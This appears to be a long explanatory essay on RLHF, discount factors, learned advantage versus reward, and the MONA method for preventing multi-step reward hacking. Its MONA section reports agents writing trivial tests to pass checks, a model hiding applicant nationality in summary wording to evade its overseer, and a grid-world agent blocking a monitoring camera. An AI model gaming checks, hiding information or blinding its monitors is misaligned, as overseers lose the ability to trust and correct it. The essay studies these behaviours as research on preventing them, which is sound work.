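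In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) considered rewards that depend only on the level of progress before and after a step. They called such a reward *loop-neutral* if every sequence of steps that returns to its starting level earns zero in total. They proved that such a reward is loop-neutral only if it is a difference, h(after) − h(before), for some function h.

The proof starts with F(a, b), the reward for moving from level a to level b. A loop from 0 to a, on to b and back to 0 must earn zero, and so must the shorter loop from 0 to b and back. Subtracting the second total from the first gives F(a, b) = F(0, b) − F(0, a), so the reward for any move is the difference between the values assigned to its two levels. To reward picking up the duck without rewarding every repetition, a designer must therefore penalize putting it down by the same amount.

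The theorem concerns undiscounted sums. With a discount, the total from the same plain difference around a loop depends on whether the gain or the loss comes first. At γ = 0.96, an agent that gains 1.4 and loses it 20 steps later ends up about 0.8 ahead, while one that loses 1.4 and regains it 20 steps later ends up about 0.8 behind. Repeating the gain-first loop is still worth less than gaining the 1.4 once and keeping it, so the discount mainly encourages the agent to reach a good-looking state early and stay there.

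Removing the discount doesn't help if the training algorithm doesn't judge actions by the sum of rewards. Chen and colleagues trained agents that inspect images and store evidence for later steps. In their scheme, losing verified evidence and then regaining it leaves the total progress reward unchanged. But they proved that each action's training weight has the same sign as that action's own reward. The algorithm therefore makes the action that lost the evidence less likely, even if the loss was necessary and the agent recovered from it.

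Their agents nevertheless improved. The larger of their two models completed 60 per cent of test episodes with all the required evidence, compared with 48.5 per cent when it trained on final answers alone. The scheme lowers measured progress only when evidence stops being valid, so most preparatory steps are not penalised. A program checks this against a known list of subgoals, so mistaken regression marks are much less likely than when a person watches a robot carry the wrong object.

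### What weakens the effect

The DeepMind agent's continued training on human demonstrations works against the penalty on detours. For movements, imitation had a weight of 1 and reinforcement learning a weight of 0.5. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose the detour is a single choice that comes up equally often in the demonstrations and in the agent's practice. If people take the detour 90 per cent of the time, and taking it lowers the agent's return by 1.2 compared with standing still, imitation and reinforcement learning balance when the agent takes it about 81 per cent of the time. The agent would then still usually move the box, though less often than people do.

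This protection depends on people having faced similar obstacles in the demonstrations. If a detour never appears there, imitation helps only as far as the network can generalise from other situations. The team also penalised the agent for drifting from its original imitation policy, but only in decisions about when to speak, so the penalty would not have protected a detour that involved moving an object.

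Additional progress marks can help more. Suppose raters mark the moment when the way to the shelf becomes clear, ten steps after the solver starts moving the box, and 90 per cent of those marks are positive. This raises the discounted return at γ = 0.96 by about 1.5, from −1.2 to +0.3. The raters could still disapprove of the solver picking up the wrong object, as long as they recognised the useful result a few seconds later.

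The numbers also depend on the assumption that most raters judge the step of moving the box by how it looks. If 80 per cent of them saw the obstacle and marked the step as progress, its learned reward would be +1.4, and neither the discount factor nor the training rule would make the agent avoid it.

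## When a judgement of one step already accounts for the future

A rater who sees why the box has to move gives that step a good score, so the agent has no reason to avoid it. If every score reflected a step's full effect on the rest of the run, an agent that looked only one step ahead would do as well as one that planned further. This is the best reply to the worry about myopic agents, and it holds mathematically. But it relies on the rater for all the foresight, and how much damage the rater's errors do depends on how engineers use the scores.

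### Scoring a step by its advantage

Take the robot from the first duck example, which holds the duck and faces the box. With its hand-written rewards (10 for the shelf, −1 for the floor) and γ = 0.9, the best return from the start is 6.29. Call this V\*, the value of a state when the agent acts perfectly from then on. The *optimal advantage* of an action compares it with that ideal:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

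Here Q\*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting perfectly afterwards. The best action always has an optimal advantage of 0, because it loses no return, and every worse action has a negative one. Setting the duck down loses a point and leads to a state worth 8.1, so its return is −1 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 6.29 and its optimal advantage is 0. Standing still first delays that return by one step, so its return is 0.9 × 6.29 = 5.66 and its optimal advantage is −0.63.

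Suppose a rater gives these numbers as scores, and the agent trains on them with γ = 0. The agent sets the duck down because that scores 0 and the alternative scores −0.63. In the next state, pushing the box scores 0 and every other action scores less, so the agent pushes the box. It keeps choosing the action that scores 0 until the duck is on the shelf.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proves that in any task, if the highest score available in every state is 0, an agent prefers the same actions whether it trains with γ at 0, 0.96 or 1. No agent can collect more than 0 in total, and an agent that always takes the top-scoring action collects exactly 0. The best possible return from every later state is therefore also 0, and discounting does not change it.

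This also removes the dip in utility that counted against detours in the Playhouse. If the utility there had equalled the true value of each situation, moving the box would not have lowered it, and there would have been no loss for discounting to magnify.

### How wrong a rater can be

Nobody watching a robot knows V\*. A rater is more likely to compare a step with how well this robot usually does, which is the ordinary advantage, A. Suppose the rater misjudges the value of the state after the step by an amount e, and the value of the state before it by an amount d. The advantage the rater perceives is then

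$$\hat{A} = A + \gamma e - d$$

If the rater values the starting state correctly, d is 0. A good step then gets a negative mark when the rater undervalues the resulting state by more than A/γ, which is just the true advantage A when there is no discounting.

For the half-trained robot, which put the duck down and finished the job in only half of its runs, setting the duck down had an advantage of about 3.1. To mark that step wrongly, the rater would have to undervalue the state with the duck on the floor by about 3.5 points, judging it worth less than 4.6 instead of 8.1. That means giving the robot less than a 57 per cent chance of finishing from there, when it always finishes. A fairly pessimistic rater would still mark the step correctly.

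The margin shrinks as the robot improves. Once it acts perfectly, only 0.63 points separate setting the duck down from standing still for a step. If the rater still values the starting state correctly, undervaluing the next one by 0.7 would reverse the order. Even a rater who thinks the robot has a 90 per cent chance of finishing would make that mistake.

A rater's errors partly cancel when they skew the values of the states before and after a step in the same direction. For example, a rater who thinks the robot is clumsy in every situation undervalues both. The error is harmful when it is specific to the detour, as when the rater undervalues the state with the duck on the floor but gets the state with the duck in the gripper about right.

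### Two models of what people compare

To learn from comparisons between clips, engineers need an assumption about what people compare. The *partial-return model* assumes that a rater adds up the rewards inside each clip and tends to prefer the larger sum:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_A r - \sum_B r\Big)$$

The *regret model* assumes that the rater asks how far each clip falls short of the best that was possible. For a clip that runs from state s₀ to state sₙ, with predictable outcomes and no discounting, the regret is

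$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum r + V^*(s_n)\Big)$$

which equals minus the sum of the optimal advantages in the clip. The probability of preferring A is then σ(regret of B − regret of A).

The two models can predict opposite preferences about a detour. Suppose the duck robot has four steps left, just enough to do the job, and γ = 1. In clip A it sets the duck down and pushes the box. In clip B it stands still for the same two steps. The total reward is −1 in clip A and 0 in clip B, so the partial-return model predicts that 27 people in 100 prefer clip A. But after clip A the robot can still earn its 10 points, so the clip's regret is 9 − (−1 + 10) = 0. After clip B it no longer has time to finish the job, so the regret is 9. The regret model therefore predicts that almost everyone prefers clip A.

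Knox and colleagues argue that the regret model fits people's choices better than partial return does. But most methods for learning rewards assume partial return, including the widely used method Christiano and colleagues published in 2017.

### Advantage mistaken for reward

If people compare clips by regret but the network is trained as if they compared them by partial return, it learns an approximation of the optimal advantage. The agent then adds up these advantage values as if they were rewards. If the values were exact, this would be harmless, as the proof about zero maximums shows. It would even speed up learning, because the agent would find out immediately whether a step was good.

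Training on comparisons leaves one kind of error in the learned scores uncorrected. If the network adds the same constant to the score of every step, its predictions don't change as long as the two clips have the same length, but the agent's behaviour can change a great deal. Suppose every step scores 0.2 too high and γ = 1. The agent can then collect 0.2 per step indefinitely by standing in front of the box, whereas finishing the job ends the run and stops the reward. If every step scores too low, the agent has an incentive to end the run, and it may choose a quick failure over a long detour.

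Knox and colleagues looked for this effect in 90 small grid worlds, using artificial preferences generated from the regret model. One agent took the action with the highest learned advantage. The other treated the learned advantage as a reward and maximised its sum. Their performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those, which agent did better depended on *loops*, stretches of behaviour that end where they began. If any loop had a positive total reward, the second agent repeated it forever. If every loop had a negative total, it always ended the run. Either behaviour could help or hurt, depending on whether the best policy finishes the task or continues indefinitely.

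A partial remedy is to include steps after the end of a task in the comparisons, all with a reward of zero, to give the network a fixed reference point. This moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way to it. Shifting the scores by hand so that each state's maximum was exactly 0 removed the difference between the two agents. Knox and colleagues advise against that shift in practice because it could change the best policy if people actually compare clips by partial return.

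The program that generated the preferences had access to the true advantages, so these experiments measure the harm from imperfect learning and don't include raters who misjudge a detour.

The regret model also gives a different explanation of why RLHF works for chat assistants. A conversation has many turns, but training usually treats each reply as a separate task, which amounts to γ = 0 from one turn to the next. This is hard to justify under the partial-return model, because it ignores the rest of the conversation. Choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct under the regret model, as long as the raters foresaw how the conversation would go.

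### When an agent stays at a halfway point

A rater's foresight can also cause the opposite failure, in which an agent starts the detour and never finishes it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studied reward models that treat a person's instrumental goals, which are means to something else, as terminal goals, which the person wants for their own sake.

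Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. From there it can try to reach the instrumental goal, losing 1 point of reward for each step it tries. From the instrumental goal, it can move in one step to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward once and sends the agent back to the common state. It can also stay at the instrumental goal for any number of steps.

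Suppose the terminal goal gives 20 points and each attempt to leave the common state has a 1 in 100 chance of success. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the reward model gives the instrumental goal +1 instead of −1, because people like to see the agent there. Under this model, the full cycle averages about 0.21 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal gives 1. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

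Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of reward with value is enough if the terminal reward is large and the wait is long. With the numbers above, a mixture of 93 per cent true reward and 7 per cent value keeps the agent at the halfway point. They also show that such a mixture can arise when people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends. If a reward model that scores states is then trained on comparisons of single steps, as though people judged by partial return alone, it learns the value function itself, apart from a constant.

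This differs from the result of Knox and colleagues because an advantage subtracts the value of the agent's current state. In the three-state example, staying at the instrumental goal has an optimal advantage of about −1.2 and moving on has one of 0, so an agent trained on the advantage moves on. If it were trained on the value instead, it would receive the same credit at every step it stays. Rewarding the change in utility, as DeepMind did in the Playhouse, gives some protection against this, since the agent earns nothing while its situation stays equally good.

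If the duck robot's reward were equal to the value, it would get 10 points for each step it spent holding the duck in front of a clear shelf. Placing the duck would also give it 10 points, but it would get no more after that. Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Their agent, trained on a learned reward, climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

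Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute at first, then for longer. A reward model trained on therapists' transcripts may give credit for each short success but no further credit once the patient is cured, so the AI therapist could keep repeating the first exercise. This case is only an illustration, because the theorem about slight confusion covers just the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem wherever an agent can rarely revisit high-reward states but can easily return to valuable states that yield little reward themselves.

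### Who should predict the reply to an email

Someone has to predict the future consequences that these scores take into account. In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that training at γ = 0 moves the work of prediction from the agent to its supervisor, and that nobody had shown a safety benefit large enough to justify this shift.

In one of his examples, an agent sends an email. With γ = 0, the supervisor has to decide straight away whether the email was good. With a longer horizon, the supervisor can give the email a reward of 0, wait for the reply and reward the agent then. The training algorithm passes some of that credit back to the email. This matters most for steps that look like setbacks. An email asking a customer to confirm an odd delivery address holds up the order, and its benefit is only visible once the customer answers. Ngo thought that having to judge each of AlphaGo's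 moves on its merits, instead of checking who won, would have delayed the program by years or decades.

He also argued that training on one step at a time doesn't rule out any particular behaviour. Let M(s, a) be the supervisor's approval of action a in state s. Whatever those scores are, an ordinary reward exists that favours the same actions over a full horizon:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

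Here s′ is the next state. If M is the optimal advantage, the maximum is 0 and R equals M, which is the case Knox and colleagues proved. For any other approval scores, the second term subtracts the credit the agent can collect at its next step. An agent that gains from long plans under R would also gain from them under M.

Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA, accepted much of this. He agreed that approval is a handicap if people can specify the right reward, that perfect approval can be converted into a perfect reward, and that an agent trained one step at a time may still think many steps ahead. But he thought errors in a reward were more dangerous than errors in approval. A small mistake in a reward can make a disastrous plan the best one, because the agent searches for any route that earns more. With approval, a person would have to approve of the harmful actions. Shah's example was a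 boat-racing game in which an agent went round in circles to collect points, which someone watching would not have approved of. Somebody has to predict consequences a century away in any case, and Shah preferred to have people do it, with AI assistance, because nobody could yet trust the agent's own idea of a good result.

Shah also suggested that a supervisor could watch the whole run before scoring its individual steps. Ngo accepted that this "semi-myopic" scheme would remove part of the handicap, since the supervisor could read the reply before scoring the email. But if the agent had misled the supervisor during the run, every step that contributed to the deception would get a higher score. Ngo also conceded that plans lasting decades require some prediction under any scheme, and that approval comes naturally when people already know how they want a task done.

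The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger defended a different kind of myopic training, in which the agent learns to imitate what a person with extensive AI help would do and is scored only on how closely it matches. Nobody has to evaluate the consequences of the agent's actions. Ngo called this a reasonable exception but doubted that such agents could compete with others. Hubinger said he cared more about how an agent thinks than about how it was trained, and found it plausible that long-horizon training could produce an agent that thinks short-sightedly.

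### MONA and reward hacking over several steps

Farquhar and colleagues tested the case for approval experimentally. Their method, MONA (*Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*), adds an approval term to one-step training.

The aim is to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers don't want. Farquhar and colleagues focus on hacks that need at least two steps. The early steps lead to reward only later, so an agent that doesn't learn from later rewards has no incentive to take them unless the overseer happens to approve of them.

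In theory, MONA need not reduce performance. If the approval equals the value of the next state under perfect play, MONA finds the best policy, for the same reason that acting greedily on the optimal advantage does. If the approval is instead how well an imperfect expert expects to do from the next state, the agent still does at least as well as that expert.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. The first two had two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model.

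- *Writing tests, then code.* The model turned a programming problem into test cases, then wrote a program that had to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but was not asked whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and programs that passed them but failed separate, high-quality tests. With MONA it earned less of the measured reward and wrote better programs.
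- *Loan applications.* The model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan on the basis of the summary alone. The designers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time and the applicant's finances predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore score at most 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. With ordinary training, the model exceeded that limit by hiding nationality in the wording, for example by describing the same facts more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it scored about 0.4, and changing the stated nationality made no difference.
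- *Camera Dropbox.* In a small grid world, the agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the run when it sees one go in. An agent with a long horizon learns to push a box in front of the camera and then put both boxes in the hole. With MONA it pushes in one box, as intended.

Blocking the camera and moving the box away from the shelf both bring no immediate reward but make a larger one possible later. MONA relies only on the overseer's judgement to distinguish a useful detour from the first step of a hack. It discourages blocking the camera because the overseer gives that step no credit, and it would also discourage moving the box if the overseer failed to see the point of it.

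Camera Dropbox also shows how much performance depends on the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues computed the approval from a policy that did the task as intended, then added random noise to imitate an overseer with poor foresight. The noisier the approval, the further ahead the agent had to look to do the task well. With no approval at all, it needed a longer horizon to solve the task in any form. But longer horizons also made it more likely to block the camera. At moderate noise, some range of horizons still gave good performance without hacking, but designers of a real system would not know that range in advance.

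### What the overseer can recognise

In a 2025 interview on his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan pressed David Lindner, who worked on MONA, on why the method had succeeded in the programming task. If trivial tests earn as much as thorough ones, nothing in the training steers the model away from them. Lindner conceded this for a score that measured only correctness, but he still didn't expect trivial tests, because the model doesn't tend to write them at the start of training. He thought the model doing the scoring in the actual experiment had probably also favoured more thorough tests, even though it wasn't instructed to. MONA's success there may therefore have depended partly on an overseer that was slightly better than the designers had asked for. Lindner considered this realistic, since a person would also find it odd to see the same trivial test again and again.

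Filan also raised Ngo's argument about an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to imagine the rest of the book. If the finished book would persuade the supervisor through propaganda, the imagined book might do so too, and the first paragraph would get a high score for leading to it. Lindner accepted that such a policy could be optimal under MONA, but he thought training was unlikely to find it, because the early steps of such a plan would usually look strange to a person and score lower than ordinary ones.

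A drawback of that reply is that necessary detours can look strange too. Lindner answers that people are much better at recognising a good idea than at having one. He often sees research proposals that he would not have thought of but can tell are worth pursuing. AlphaGo's 37th move, which Farquhar and colleagues give as an example of what MONA would lose, may be a less clear case than it seems. According to Filan, the commentators found the move unusual but did not dismiss it, and Lee Sedol thought about it for a long time. Filan added that some opening moves discovered by Go programs make sense to people only after about ten more moves.

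He proposed training a Go program with MONA, using a good amateur's judgement as the approval, to see how far the program could surpass its overseer. The experiment would measure how much performance the program loses by lacking foresight when an unfamiliar strategy is a good one, which the three environments don't measure. Lindner welcomed the idea and said that his team had hoped to include more realistic demonstrations. He and his colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where developers can still detect and correct most reward hacks.

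### Letting the overseer see what happens

One way to help a short-sighted overseer is to show them the result of a step before they score it. Farquhar and colleagues tried an automated version in the loan task. After the model wrote its summary, a frozen copy of a model made the loan decision, and the result of that decision served as the approval. The hidden use of nationality returned, as the model being trained learned to write summaries whose tone pushed the frozen copy towards the rewarded decision.

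Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank the ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is for overseers to ask whether the step would help them if they had to finish the task themselves. This is also the most restrictive, because the agent gets no credit for a step that its overseer couldn't build on. Next, overseers can predict how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, which requires them to understand a plan but not to carry it out. Prediction markets and simulations depend on outcomes more. At the other extreme, the overseer waits for the whole run to finish and scores each step by the final result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

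*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the grid-world experiment and extends it to learned approval. It examines how far approval can depend on outcomes before MONA loses its protection. Approval that depends less on outcomes is safer, but it makes a useful detour that looks like a mistake harder to approve. An overseer who judges without seeing outcomes has to understand beforehand why the box must move, while one who judges by outcomes only has to see the duck on the shelf.

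Designers can also change the length of a step. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the agent could not do irreparable harm, and gives the example of letting an agent work for an hour instead of a day before someone checks whether its approach is sound. If one step covers everything from setting the duck down to placing it on the shelf, the overseer judges the detour and its benefit together and doesn't have to predict anything. But a longer step also gives the agent more opportunity to hack its reward before anyone checks, and MONA does not protect against a hack completed within a single step.

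## Experiments with human trainers: whether people look ahead when they give rewards

If an agent learns from scores for single steps, the people who give the scores have to consider each step's later consequences. W. Bradley Knox, Peter Stone and their co-authors have tested whether people do this, first by having them reward an agent while it acted, and later by asking them to compare short clips. The participants did look ahead to some extent, and in one task they seem to have accepted a move away from the goal. But they also gave positive rewards so often that an agent with a long horizon often got more reward by never finishing its task.

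### Training an agent with two keys

In the experiments by Knox and Stone, a person watched an agent on a screen and pressed one key to reward it or another to punish it. Each press counted as 1 or −1, and faster pressing gave stronger feedback. Because people react with a delay, the program credited each press to what the agent had done a moment earlier (0.15 to 0.4 seconds earlier in one of the two tasks). The program used this data to learn a reward model that predicted how much reward the person would give for each action in each state.

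Knox and Stone had introduced this method in 2009 under the name TAMER. A TAMER agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward and ignores everything that follows, so its discount factor γ is 0. To study agents that look further ahead, Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, introduced VI-TAMER. It keeps the reward model and adds *value iteration*, a standard planning method that repeatedly recalculates the value of every state:

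$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[\hat{R}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

Here R̂ is the predicted human reward and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The agent knows how its moves work, but it learns about the goal only from the key presses. The program updated every state about 40 times per step, so the agent adjusted its plans to new feedback within a few steps. Knox and Stone could therefore attribute differences between groups to the discount factor rather than to poor planning.

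They used this agent in a grid world, a maze of 30 cells in which the shortest route from start to goal takes 19 moves. They recruited trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The trainers first steered the robot themselves, then practised training it, and finally had to "teach the robot to find the water as fast as possible". The trainers could decide what to reward.

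The other task was *mountain car*, a standard test problem in which a car in a valley between two hills has to reach the top of one. Its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it has to drive back and forth between the slopes to build up speed.

### A move away from the goal

In mountain car, the car has to move away from the goal before reaching it. If a trainer punished every such move, a TAMER agent would stay in the valley.

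Knox and Stone took the reward models of 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on this task in an earlier study. They froze the models and used each one to train new agents at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. The agents did best at low discount factors, including 0.

Knox and Stone did not report how the trainers scored the move away from the goal, but we can infer something about it from the good results at γ = 0. An agent with γ = 0 gets no credit for a later climb, and by the end of training its chance of acting at random had fallen below 1 in 10,000. If the car still reached the hilltop, the reward model must have scored backing away, or at least letting the car roll back, above driving towards the goal when the choice mattered.

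This is evidence against the second link in the argument about myopic agents, which says that trainers give necessary detours regression marks. Mountain car may be an unusually easy case, though. The reward models came from the trainers' third run, so most trainers had probably already seen the car fail to climb straight up. They also didn't need to imagine the later climb, because rewarding the car for speeding up in whichever direction it was already rolling would have taught it to swing back and forth. A local judgement can favour a detour if something visible, such as rising speed, shows that the detour is working.

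Live training also lets people discover their mistakes. A trainer who punishes the car for backing up soon sees it stuck in the valley and can start rewarding the move. The raters in DeepMind's Playhouse marked recordings of finished episodes, so they couldn't see how an agent responded to their marks and then correct themselves.

### Positive circuits

The same 19 reward models failed when the agents looked far ahead. At γ = 1, the car never reached the hilltop in the last 500 of 4,000 episodes with any of the models, which is the worst possible performance. The same was true of 18 of the models at γ = 0.99. Yet with every model, the agent at γ = 1 collected more predicted human reward per episode than the agent at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and each kept passing through roughly the same states until the episode ended.

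Knox and Stone traced the problem to how much people praise. In an earlier study by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave more rewards than punishments during the first quarter of training, when agents usually perform worst. Knox and Stone then checked 46 trainers from their own earlier work on mountain car and the video game Tetris. In total, 45 gave more reward than punishment and one gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game gave more reward than punishment.

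When trainers give mostly positive feedback, there is usually a loop of behaviour that earns a positive total reward each time the agent repeats it. Knox and Stone call this a *positive circuit*. An episodic task ends when the agent reaches the goal, so the agent then stops earning reward.

Suppose a trainer gives 1 point for each step towards the goal and takes away 0.6 for each step back. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and earn 1 point, or it can step back and forth forever and gain 0.4 points every two steps:

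| Discount factor | Return from finishing | Return from stepping back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 19.6 |
| 1 | 1 | unlimited |

This trainer correctly judges every step as progress or regression, yet the agent still avoids the goal if γ is 0.9 or more. Under the potential-based rule that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999, undiscounted rewards sum to zero around any loop, so the trainer would have to subtract a full point for each step back. The Playhouse reward also summed to zero around a loop before discounting, because it was based on changes in utility, but the two-key trainers had to balance rewards and punishments themselves.

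One weakness of the mountain-car result is that its reward models came from people training agents with γ = 0, and those people might have given different feedback to an agent that looked further ahead. Knox and Stone therefore had new trainers teach VI-TAMER agents in the grid world, each agent with one of five discount factors. A session ended when the agent had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained, with 7 to 10 for each discount factor.

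The share of agents that reached the goal all five times fell as the discount factor rose. The difference from γ = 0 was not statistically significant at γ = 0.7 (p = 0.44), but it was at 0.9 (p = 0.03) and at 1 (p = 0.0006). Knox and Stone first reported the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, where they found at least one positive circuit in 35 of the 42 reward models (83 per cent). A positive circuit would keep an agent that maximised the undiscounted sum of rewards from reaching the goal.

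The trainers also changed their behaviour to suit the agent. All of them gave more reward than punishment at γ = 0, but most gave more punishment than reward at 0.99 and 1. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group noticed that the robot hardly responded to praise and wrote that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." Such feedback depends on how the agent learns as well as on how good the step was, so a reward model trained on it could mislead an agent that learns differently, even in the same maze. Adapting often wasn't enough, since half of the trainers who mostly punished still left a positive circuit in their reward model.

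A designer could count all feedback as negative, so that an agent always gains by ending the episode sooner. Knox and Stone rejected this because it works only if every possible ending is a success. In a later experiment, they added a pit to the maze that was closer to the start than the goal was. In that maze, a trainer who only punished the robot would probably teach it to go straight to the pit.

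### Sending the agent back to the start

Instead, Knox and Stone had the program move the agent back to the start when it reached the goal and treat the next run as a continuation of the last, so finishing no longer cut off the reward. In the example with the step back and forth, an agent that keeps completing the route now earns 1 point per step, for a discounted total of 100 at γ = 0.99, compared with 19.6 for staying in the loop. General praise does less harm here because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends.

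Knox and Stone repeated the grid-world experiment in this form with 107 trainers. Success was about equally common at discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, and 0.99 had the highest share of agents that reached the goal all five times. Knox and Stone describe this result as the first success in training an agent with a long horizon from live human reward. Performance was lower at a discount factor of 1, which is unsuitable for an endless task because any steady positive reward then adds up to infinity.

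The maze with the pit gave a similar result. At γ = 0.99, VI-TAMER agents were far more likely to reach the goal ten times if they experienced the task as continuing than if their episodes ended at the goal or in the pit (p < 0.0001). When episodes ended there, a weaker planning method did better than VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planner was less likely to find the positive circuits, so failing to maximise the reward helped it do the task.

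They then tested what the successful agents from the first continuing experiment had learned besides the route. In the first test, each agent started from each of ten cells that were not on the shortest path. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the goal from all ten. Agents with lower discount factors did this less often, although they may also have had less practice in those cells.

For the second test, Knox and Stone blocked the route two cells before the goal, so the agent had to find a way round that differed from the route it had learned. It had 100 steps to do so:

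| Discount factor | Agents that got round the obstacle |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0.7 | none |
| 0.9 | 1 of 14 |
| 0.99 | 9 of 19 |
| 1 | 1 of 12 |

With a high discount factor, a large reward near the goal can raise the value of cells throughout the maze, including cells on a route that the trainer never taught. An agent with γ = 0 has only the predicted scores for individual actions, and near the obstacle those scores are still higher for actions along the old route. Its trainer may have known where the goal was, but the agent could not use that knowledge once the route changed. But a long horizon did not reliably produce a detour, since 10 of the 19 agents at γ = 0.99 failed the test.

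### When the agent plans only near its own position

VI-TAMER can recalculate the value of every state because there are only 30 of them. In a larger task, an agent has to concentrate its planning on states it can reach soon. Knox and Stone built a version that did this by simulating runs of up to 40 steps from the agent's current state. They still used a continuing task and a γ of 0.99, but these agents took a median of 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER.

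Their explanation again involves praise. All states start with a value of 0, and the trainer's mostly positive feedback raises the value of cells the agent has already visited. The agent therefore tends to stay near those cells, and distant ones remain at 0. It has little reason to approach the goal until the trainer has rewarded steps close to it, which the trainer can't do until the agent gets there. An agent can therefore avoid a necessary detour even if nobody has ever marked the detour as a mistake, because familiar behaviour already brings plenty of reward.

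Knox and Stone found a similar problem when they made mountain car continuous and reused the 19 old reward models. At γ = 0.99, agents took an average of 153 fewer steps per episode than in the episodic version. But performance still fell as γ rose above 0.7, and it was especially poor above 0.9.

Knox and Stone therefore recommended short-sighted agents for practical applications at the time and long horizons for research. A short-sighted agent avoids most of the harm from excessive praise, but it depends on the trainer to recognise each necessary detour.

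### What people compare in short clips

The key-press experiments measure how well agents perform, which is only indirect evidence of people's foresight. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested foresight more directly in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They asked people which of two short clips they preferred, to find out whether people judge a clip by the rewards within it (partial return) or by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour (regret).

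The clips showed a delivery van on a map of 10 by 10 cells. The van gained 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either ended the run. It lost 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick. Some cells had a coin that added 1 point or a roadblock that subtracted 1. Participants learned these values as dollar amounts and drove the van themselves. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Knox and colleagues excluded people who did badly on a test of the rules or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

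They scored each model's predictions with the same logarithmic penalty that is used to fit reward models, so a lower number is better:

| Model | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model predicted people's choices better, but neither model was very accurate. A penalty of 0.57 means that a model gave a typical choice a probability of roughly 57 per cent, and a penalty of 0.62 means about 54 per cent.

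In a second analysis, Knox and colleagues separated the two influences. They grouped pairs of clips by the difference in reward between the two clips. Within each group, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's situation improved more, measured by comparing the best return it could get from its starting and ending positions. People were therefore considering more than the points earned during the clip.

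This counts against the first step of the argument about myopic agents if "local" means that people consider only immediate rewards. But people could produce this result without much foresight. On a map with a visible destination, a van's prospects mostly improve as it gets closer, so a person who prefers the van to move closer will often agree with the regret model. That person and the model would disagree when the van has to drive away from the destination to get round an obstacle. Knox and colleagues did not report such cases separately, so we can't tell from their overall result whether people approved of those detours.

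Knox and colleagues do illustrate the difference with a step that loses reward but is necessary. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit. In the other, a car escapes a crash by scraping along the wall. Only the second car has lost any reward, so the partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the first clip. The regret model predicts that they will prefer the second, and Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers will. That seems likely, but the picture shows the coming crash as clearly as the scrape. In the duck example, a rater may have to notice that the robot has only one gripper and that a box blocks the shelf to see why the duck should go on the floor.

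The participants also had advantages that raters of an open-ended assistant or household robot often lack. They could see the whole map and had learned what every object was worth. Knox and colleagues designed the task so that people would easily recognise bad behaviour but struggle to work out the best behaviour from most positions. Even so, the consequences that mattered were only a few moves away and followed fixed rules.

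### Getting raters to look further ahead

If people's judgements are only partly far-sighted, designers could try to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this with the delivery van. In each experiment, they tried to move one group towards the regret model and another towards partial return, and compared both with a control group.

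The first method was to display a number next to each clip, which was its regret for one group (43 people) and its partial return for the other (39 people). Participants did not have to use the number, but in both groups their choices moved significantly towards the corresponding model. This shows that people can take future consequences into account if someone has already calculated them. The method is impractical because the calculation needs the true reward, which is what designers are trying to learn from the raters.

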